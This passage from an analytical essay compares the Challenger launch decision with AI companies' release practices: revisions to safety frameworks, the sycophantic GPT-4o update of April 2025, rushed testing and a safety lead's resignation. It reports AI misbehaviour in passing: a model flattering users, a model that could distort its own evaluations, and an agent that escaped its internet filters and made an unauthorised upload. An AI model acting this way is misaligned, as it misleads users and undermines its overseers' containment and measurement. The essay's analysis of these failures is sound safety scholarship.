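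- *False assurance from prior success* is the nearest equivalent to the production of culture. It means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. It leaves out the analysis, the official acceptance and the numerical limit, which in Vaughan's account made the belief convincing to competent engineers.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps her name but has a narrower meaning. Barkett and colleagues are mainly concerned with warnings that never reach the people in charge. At NASA, in Vaughan's view, everyone knew about the O-ring damage, and the organisation's structure kept them from seeing how serious it was.
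- *Erosion of independent oversight* comes mostly from the Boeing case, in which the company's own employees did much of the certification work for the American aviation regulator. Vaughan treats weak regulators as part of structural secrecy, because NASA's depended on its engineers to tell them what was serious.

These changes make the theory easier to apply and harder to refute. Almost any company with competitors, separate departments and no disasters so far would show some signs of pressure, secrecy and false assurance. The evidence from AI companies is also thin in places. For example, Barkett and colleagues assert that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite to support this were published in 2018 or earlier, before any developer had published a safety framework, so they are not evidence of how companies now decide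 on releases.

The main weakness, which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, is that the full evidence for normalization of deviance exists only after a disaster. The public evidence about AI companies also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test that compares successive versions of each company's safety framework. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that allow adjustments for competition should become entrenched.

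### How the safety frameworks have changed

OpenAI called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document." In April 2025 it issued a second version, which Fortune (2025) largely described as looser. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

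The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong enough protection could have passed under either version. The clause on rivals was a substantial change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

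Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. The special clause's duty to announce an adjustment does not cover this assessment. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's next model seem to add less danger, and so make it easier to approve, without anyone invoking the clause.

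Other parts of the second version were stricter. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risk that a model might act against its developers inside the company. But the commentary objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

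OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model while still linking to the April 2025 version. That version required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but some Astra training continued in environments that met the new requirements. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether those requirements counted as adequate safeguards.

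OpenAI has added to the framework without replacing it. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards as a series, from sandboxes during research, through monitoring of internal use, to protection against misuse after release.

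Anthropic loosened its policy more plainly. In September 2023 it became the first developer to publish such a framework and promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

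The table lists the main revisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with OpenAI's additions in 2026.

| Date | Document | What changed | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Set out thresholds and required safeguards more clearly; allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing | Mixed | A year's experience with the first version |
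| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Recommended security levels for its thresholds; added an approach to models that deceive their developers | Tighter | Work with outside experts and experience of using the framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Added the clause on rivals' releases; dropped persuasion; gave AI self-improvement its own category | Mixed | More capable models, more frequent releases, more developers, and experience |
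| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards must withstand | Looser | Anthropic described the change as minor |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; expanded its treatment of models that resist control | Tighter | Lessons from earlier versions and new research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause; added safety roadmaps and risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | To avoid slowing development, according to Semafor |
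| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Added a public account of how its practices meet legal requirements | Little change | Californian and European law |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, new research requirements | Required stronger isolation and wider monitoring; promised to revise the main framework | Tighter | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, guidelines on safety cases | Proposed written safety arguments before frontier training continues | Tighter, but not yet binding | More capable models and recent lessons |

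### Learning or normalization?

OpenAI's changes in August and September 2026 are consistent with the company learning from warning signs. They came within weeks of a serious incident and a worrying assessment of Astra. The proposed safety documentation would also put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

The biggest relaxations of the frameworks fit normalization as Barkett and colleagues define it. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 decision both make a company's caution depend on its competitors. The companies have tended to tighten their rules on testing and containing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened promises that could leave them behind a rival. Learning and competition may have shaped different parts of the same frameworks, but nine entries are too few to establish this.

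The timing of revisions is also hard to interpret, because leading developers release models so often that almost any revision comes soon after a competitor's launch. Some revisions had other causes, such as new laws. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. That looks more like a response to its own deadline than to a rival or a safety finding, and the test has no category for it.

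Companies also choose how to explain their revisions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the version containing the clause on rivals as introducing "stronger requirements". OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from that version because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, and METR lists it among the risks that version 3.0 covers. The two companies had access to much the same research but moved in opposite directions, so at least one was probably responding to more than the evidence.

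A more basic problem is that the test would have misclassified NASA. When the booster engineers found erosion, they calculated how deep it could go, tested a damaged ring and set a limit. Barkett and colleagues would have to classify this as learning because the engineers changed their standard in response to new safety information, yet it is the original case of normalization. Anthropic, by contrast, made a single public decision to give up its promise to pause. That may have been unwise, but it was a deliberate response to competition, and Vaughan's theory is about people who come to accept a danger without noticing that their standards have changed.

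A test closer to her theory would be to follow similar incidents over time and check whether a company rates later ones as less serious. If OpenAI logged another unauthorised upload like the one to GitHub, it could pause the model again or record the incident as low-severity and carry on. The company has had a policy of disclosing such incidents since September 2026, and its disclosures could eventually provide the evidence if it also publishes how it rated each incident.

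## What counts as evidence when metrics and expert testers disagree about a release?

NASA's limit on O-ring erosion applied to damage that engineers could measure. People who suspect a danger that nobody has measured can only offer their judgement against other people's figures. Thiokol's engineers were in this position on the night before the Challenger launch. Some of OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025. They had doubts about an update to ChatGPT, which the company released and then withdrew within days.

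### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Early that afternoon, after high winds had stopped a launch attempt, a NASA manager at Marshall was the first to raise the forecast cold, asking whether it worried Thiokol's engineers. It did, and by evening they had faxed charts, some handwritten, to Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed 34 participants in the main call, which began at about 8.45 p.m. Fourteen were at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy.

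Roger Boisjoly argued that cold could make the O-rings seal too late. Gas pressure had to push the first ring into place before the joint bent open, and a cold ring would be harder and slower to move. He compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring moved too late, the second might no longer be able to seal either. He had also inspected the boosters from the January 1985 launch, the coldest until then, and found jet-black grease between the rings, along an arc of 80 degrees in one booster and 110 degrees in the other.

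Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on an October 1985 flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less soot on that flight. When people asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base".

The engineers could not convert Thiokol's bench tests of cold rings into a chance of failure in flight, partly because the company had put so little effort into getting the numbers they needed. Two of them, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get more data since October. That month Boisjoly complained that managers were not supporting the team working on the seals, and Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the team's delays with the word "HELP!" By December the team had run one hot-gas test, which suggested that the test chamber needed redesigning.

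Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature at the January 1985 launch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected. He later testified that NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without it, and that the limit might delay launches until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

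Mulloy had a point, because Thiokol was arguing for a new limit with the same data it had used to support earlier launches, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Boisjoly's main chart came unchanged from a briefing where it had helped explain why the shuttle could keep flying. The 53°F limit was the lowest temperature in NASA's experience, and nobody had calculated that the danger began there. But Mulloy's worry about waiting until April concerned a permanent rule. In an earlier, smaller call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later on launch day, so following the engineers' advice might have delayed the launch by only hours or days.

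Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them again and gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and also gave up. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers made the decision without the engineers.

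In tests, a ring had still sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it, and the managers concluded that a ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far. The actual margin was less than two and a half times the erosion of 1981, and a ring in a nozzle joint had lost more than 0.125 inch in April 1985. The tests were also done at ordinary temperatures, so they could not show whether a cold ring would move in time to seal.

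At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching. Hardy said that the advisers he consulted at Marshall during the break had agreed with him. The engineers whom Vaughan counts as favouring the launch may therefore have stayed silent in the Utah room or been at Marshall in Alabama.

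### The burden of proof

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail and found none, so he changed his mind. He said he had not realised until days later that the roles had switched.

Nobody could have met that standard. When Feynman questioned Boisjoly at a hearing, he pointed out that five of the boosters' six joints of this kind had not failed. An engineer who had "proved" that all six would fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of them. The cold made failure more likely but not certain, so a demand for certainty would rule out even a correct warning.

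The evidence for launching had gaps too. Mulloy cited two tests in which gas pressure had seated a ring at 30°F. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether those rings had been in an actual joint, he said they had been in a scaled test device. The coldest test he knew of with both the putty and the ring was at 40°F, on a development motor in which technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand. In an ordinary readiness review, these gaps would have been a reason to delay the launch.

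Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued that the forecast was outside the boosters' qualified temperature range, which he understood to be 40 to 90°F. This argument did not depend on any link between cold and soot. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The line was muted during this exchange, so the engineers in Utah could not hear it.

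Something similar happened the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), worried that ice from the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and their director did not take Rockwell's statement as a refusal. The Commission found the statement ambiguous, but also thought NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. Ice did not cause the accident, but two groups of NASA managers had treated two contractors' doubts in much the same way within about ten hours, which suggests that the problem went beyond Mulloy.

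### The flights missing from the charts

The temperature record supported the engineers more strongly than their charts did. On the call, people compared damaged flights with one another. Since soot had got past rings at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter much. But to tell whether cold raises the risk, they needed to compare how often damage occurred at each temperature, which meant also counting the undamaged flights, most of which had launched in warm weather. The Presidential Commission later printed two plots, one with only the damaged flights and one with all flights. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the case to show students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

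Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), estimated the danger in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used the 23 earlier launches for which there were data on the O-rings, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event varies with something else. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

Here *p* is the chance of heat damage to an O-ring, *T* is the temperature, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the record. If *b* is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Dalal and his colleagues found strong evidence of this. They then estimated the chance that damage would lead to a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13 per cent, and at 60°F as roughly 2 per cent.

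These estimates are uncertain because Dalal and his colleagues had to assume that the trend continued to 22°F below the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. If the estimates were about right, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk of losing the shuttle and its crew by 11 percentage points. Launching that morning made sense only if avoiding the delay was worth that added risk.

Even so, a 13 per cent risk of disaster means that the launch would probably have succeeded. The estimate would not have proved that the joint would fail, even if the engineers had produced it the night before the launch. Better data could have helped them only if NASA had been willing to postpone the launch because of a risk, without proof of failure.

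IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes part of the disaster to NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit used the O-rings as a worked example when it advised NASA on analysing trends and probabilities.

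The statistician Edward Tufte argued that the engineers had the information they needed but displayed it badly, and that a full chart would probably have changed the decision. Aerossurance doubts that anyone had gathered all the data in one place by then. *Representation and Misrepresentation* calls Tufte's verdict an ethical failure, because he blamed the engineers without being sure of his facts. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and the people questioning them worked with the same incomplete comparison.

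### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of metrics, and nearly all of them supported release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, by default with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes such updates by scoring the model's responses to prompts with a set of reward signals, then adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Engineers combined it with other changes, such as those to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with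 users).

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared those versions on live users in an A/B test, and the winner was a version known internally as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and reported that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

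The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved. A model that had learned to flatter people in training could also do well in the test by flattering them.

The return rate was also a doubtful measure of whether ChatGPT was good for people. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even then, a rise in daily use would not show that users were better off.

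Averages can also hide harm to a small minority. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. That would be about seven people in a test of 10,000, far too few to affect an overall preference score, but 350,000 people among 500 million users.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff also try each model by hand, in what they call a "vibe check". Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. It says some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault, and OpenAI's phrase "subjective flags" understates their warning. Outsiders can't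 tell which account is right, because OpenAI has an interest in making the warning seem vague and the reporters did not name the employees.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. As at Thiokol, people knew about the problem but lacked the measurement that might have settled the argument.

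OpenAI then chose its metrics over its testers and released HH to all users on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about the model's absurd praise. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

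OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in a fuller account on 2 May and described the release as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had criticised the first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

### How the two decisions compare

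| | Challenger, January 1986 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt | Cold O-rings might seal too slowly | The model felt off, and perhaps too flattering |
| Grounds for it | Soot on earlier boosters, bench tests and knowledge of the joint | Hands-on use of the model |
| Evidence for going ahead | 24 earlier flights, tests of damaged rings, two cold tests | Good test scores, user preferences and return rates |
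| What was missing | Undamaged flights on the charts; tests of a complete cold joint | A test for sycophancy |
| Outcome of the argument | Thiokol's managers reversed their advice | OpenAI overrode the testers' doubts |
| First sign of trouble | Within 73 seconds | Within about two days |

In both cases, the people in charge treated a gap in testing as a weakness in the warning. When no test covers the danger experts are worried about, good results on other tests are not evidence against their warning. OpenAI's math and coding scores had no bearing on whether the model flattered people, and Thiokol's tests of damaged rings had little bearing on how cold rings would perform.

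OpenAI asked itself whether to *withhold* the update because of subjective doubts, which made release the default. Still, neither of its accounts describes anyone demanding that the testers prove the model harmful or pressing them to change their advice, whereas at Thiokol the engineers' own managers changed the company's recommendation after a customer objected. OpenAI's testers also had one advantage over Boisjoly, because they could read the model's replies, while he had to predict how a joint would behave in untried conditions.

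Neither case shows how often experts' concerns should override metrics. Both are well known because the doubters were right. Companies rarely publicise releases that worried their testers and then caused no trouble. A rule that let any tester stop any release would probably block many harmless ones.

A wrong decision also had much more serious consequences for NASA, which could not call Challenger back, than for OpenAI, which could replace its model in about a day. This made it reasonable for OpenAI to release with less certainty than a launch requires, but it also made caution easy. The company could have extended the update to more users gradually while it investigated the complaint about tone, rather than releasing it to everyone in two days.

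Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG may have made HH harder to judge, because testers used to one flattering model might see the next as only slightly worse. That would resemble the gradual acceptance Vaughan found at NASA, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

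Investigators could trace the deaths of Challenger's crew to one joint, but the harm from the April update, HH, is much harder to establish. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But the cases span months and several versions of the model, while HH was in general use for only a few days. In the best-known case, a teenager who died in April had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released.

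OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious and annoyed its most vocal users. Dependence and delusion were easier to miss. Altman had received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, and the company was not then searching conversations for signs of distress. A company can therefore withdraw a product quickly after complaints and still be slow to discover more serious harm.

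### What OpenAI changed, and whether it has kept to it

In its second account, OpenAI promised to formally consider a model's behaviour before every launch, so that hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality faults could block a release. Previously, the tests that could block one had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its release.

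Other changes dealt with the missing evidence. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would improve its A/B tests, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight in the feedback it used.

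The next major model, GPT-5, became the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement.

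These results suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they provide little evidence of whether it applied its new release rule. Better training and a sycophancy test could have produced a safer model without anyone giving more weight to testers' impressions. A release that OpenAI delayed because its testers objected, even though its metrics looked good, would be more direct evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such case.

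They do report that usage remained a target. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

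## How do deadlines and competition shape release decisions?

Vaughan's second mechanism, the culture of production, explains how budgets and targets can shape decisions without direct orders, because people who are used to them voluntarily give up some safety margin. At NASA, managers did not have to order engineers to accept the O-ring damage. Similarly, the memo that set a growth target for ChatGPT contained no request to release an unsafe model.

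Evidence that an AI company hurried a launch only partly shows how deadlines and competition shaped its decision. It also matters whether the people doing the safety work thought the hurry was normal, and whether the company stops a launch when stopping is expensive.

### Budgets, training and the O-rings

After the early cuts to the shuttle's budget, NASA had to compete for federal money, so its leaders watched costs and sped up the launch schedule. One early plan assumed a mission every week. By 1985 NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year, to be reached by 1990. The Presidential Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the programme. In Vaughan's view, an agency with a culture of pure science had come to operate more like a production system.

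Vaughan attributes engineers' acceptance of such conditions partly to who paid for their education. According to the sociological work she draws on, companies and government projects funded much of it. Engineers' specialised skills also made it hard to change employers, which gave them another reason to adopt their employer's priorities. NASA's managers had the same background, and one told her, "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike."

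The booster manager spent more time on parachutes than on the joints because he judged a problem's seriousness by its cost. On the joints, he told Vaughan, "we were just eroding O-rings".

The booster project's chief engineer recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't thought the joint was the best design. But a redesign would take money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to "show you've got a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". Robert Lund of Thiokol believed that the burden of proof switched on the night before the Challenger launch. If the chief engineer's memory is right, anyone who wanted to spend money on the joint had already faced that burden for years.

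One engineer told investigators in March 1986 that the schedule's importance was obvious from the people working evenings and weekends. A booster manager remembered that as launches came faster, the paperwork for each flight piled up until "the system was about to come down under its own weight". Much of that paperwork came from procedures that NASA required before the next flight, and staff could complete all of them and still have too little time to think about any one.

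Vaughan interviewed the managers in 1992, when they had good reason to blame the system rather than themselves. But NASA's conduct before the accident supports their account. The agency repeatedly postponed a permanent fix for the joint while it spent its limited money on problems it ranked as more serious. The argument from training is weaker, because engineers with much the same education design bridges and airliners that rarely fail. Training may explain why NASA's staff accepted trade-offs, but not why they made such a bad one.

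### Safety tests with a launch date attached

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

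Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may well have run every test it had planned, just as NASA's staff completed their paperwork, but its leaders had chosen the launch date before they knew the results. A tester who wanted more time would have had to give the company a reason to move the launch, and testers usually don't have one until they have had time to look for problems.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping very advanced AI under human control, resigned the month GPT-4o launched. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He was describing a long-running disagreement about priorities, so his statement is weak evidence about the tests on GPT-4o.

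OpenAI's allocation of computing power gives some support to Leike's complaint. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts a report in Fortune that his team never received the computing power it had been promised. Researchers need computing power as the booster engineers needed money for a new joint. Both organisations seem to have put work with deadlines ahead of safety work without them.

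In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened testing further, giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

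Automation works well for tests that already exist, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had not tested for sycophancy.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a model with aims of its own could use such work to distort the measurement of its abilities. There is no evidence that this model did so, but the company gave up some of the independence of its tests to save time, and recorded this in an official safety document. NASA's engineers did something similar when they wrote "acceptable risk" on their charts.

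Some evidence about OpenAI points to a cruder kind of pressure. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board briefly removed him in 2023. A chief executive who knowingly got around his company's rules would be guilty of misconduct in Vaughan's sense, like the amorally calculating manager she rejected as an explanation for Challenger. The word "seemingly" leaves the charge unproven, but a company could have both this problem and the one Vaughan found at NASA.

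### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson's "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, describes OpenAI's working habits more fully than Leike's criticism did. Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, an average of one every three and a half months.

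Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is necessary (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He blamed the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He described the attitude behind it as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*), and he said the approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

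He also felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. People who are always preparing the next launch have little time to argue for less frequent launches, much like the NASA manager who was overloaded with paperwork.

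Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of "making airplanes fly safely or nuclear reactors run without melting down". This is one man's recollection, and OpenAI may employ such people in teams he didn't deal with. But he oversaw the company's safety reports for years, so any such experts apparently had little to do with them.

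Vaughan's findings complicate Robinson's proposal. NASA had experienced flight engineers and several layers of review, yet its engineers accepted the O-ring erosion, which Vaughan attributes partly to their professional training. An aviation engineer who joined OpenAI would bring useful methods, but also experience of working to budgets and deadlines. The proposal would be more convincing if the new experts also had the authority to delay a launch.

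Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He agreed that AI had not sufficiently adopted safety practices from other fields, and described Robinson as sober and free of ideology. Zvi's newsletter labels Achiam as an OpenAI employee, but an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), says he had left in July, so he was not speaking for the company. The article also reports that some readers were more cynical and wanted people who resign on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they own and have sold.

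Achiam and Robinson both presented the problem as fairly new. Achiam thought practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough, and Robinson said AI systems had become far more dangerous within six months. Zvi disagreed, arguing that companies should have prepared earlier. The record partly supports Zvi. OpenAI was already squeezing tests into a week in 2024, so its habit of rushing began before the more dangerous models, although those models make rushing riskier.

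The essay also revived an argument about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objected to their releasing products with flaws they already knew about, which he thought sped up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the practice had been a "massive success", and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment will have revealed it.

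Brundage's distinction also applies to NASA. The shuttle was experimental, and engineers learned things from its early flights that they could not have learned from bench tests. By late 1985 they knew that hot gas was reaching the O-rings. They learned little about whether the design was sound from each further flight with the same joint, but those flights kept the programme on schedule.

In response to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done both within the previous two months.

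### Which delays count as evidence?

Delaying a release does not by itself show that a company is free of the culture of production. Vaughan cites NASA's frequent postponements as evidence that a macho, risk-taking culture did not drive its launch decisions. But those postponements are compatible with her own explanation, that engineers kept flying with a familiar flaw as long as its danger remained unproven.

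After the severe erosion of April 1985, NASA could have grounded the shuttle until it had redesigned the joint, but it did not. Doing so would have counted against Vaughan's explanation, because NASA would have stopped for a flaw it had already accepted, without proof of disaster and despite major disruption to the schedule, and would have resumed flights only once the flaw was gone. An AI company's halt is evidence against the mechanism she describes to the extent that it shares these features.

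OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, which Altman called the company's "most severe" incident. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in early September. The AZB's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out GPT-6 as AI Safety Concerns Grow* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that "safety has to become our top priority". The pause brought real changes, but almost any organisation will stop after a public disaster. NASA also stopped flying shuttles after Challenger, and its old habits still returned.

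The September pause is better evidence because the incident behind it was smaller. An agent had got past the filters that blocked its access to the internet and had used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, and training was still on hold on 28 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This was the second time OpenAI had stopped after a containment failure, whereas NASA in 1985 waived its launch constraint for flight after flight. Still, OpenAI paused training, and deadline pressure is greatest when a finished product is waiting to be released.

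### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

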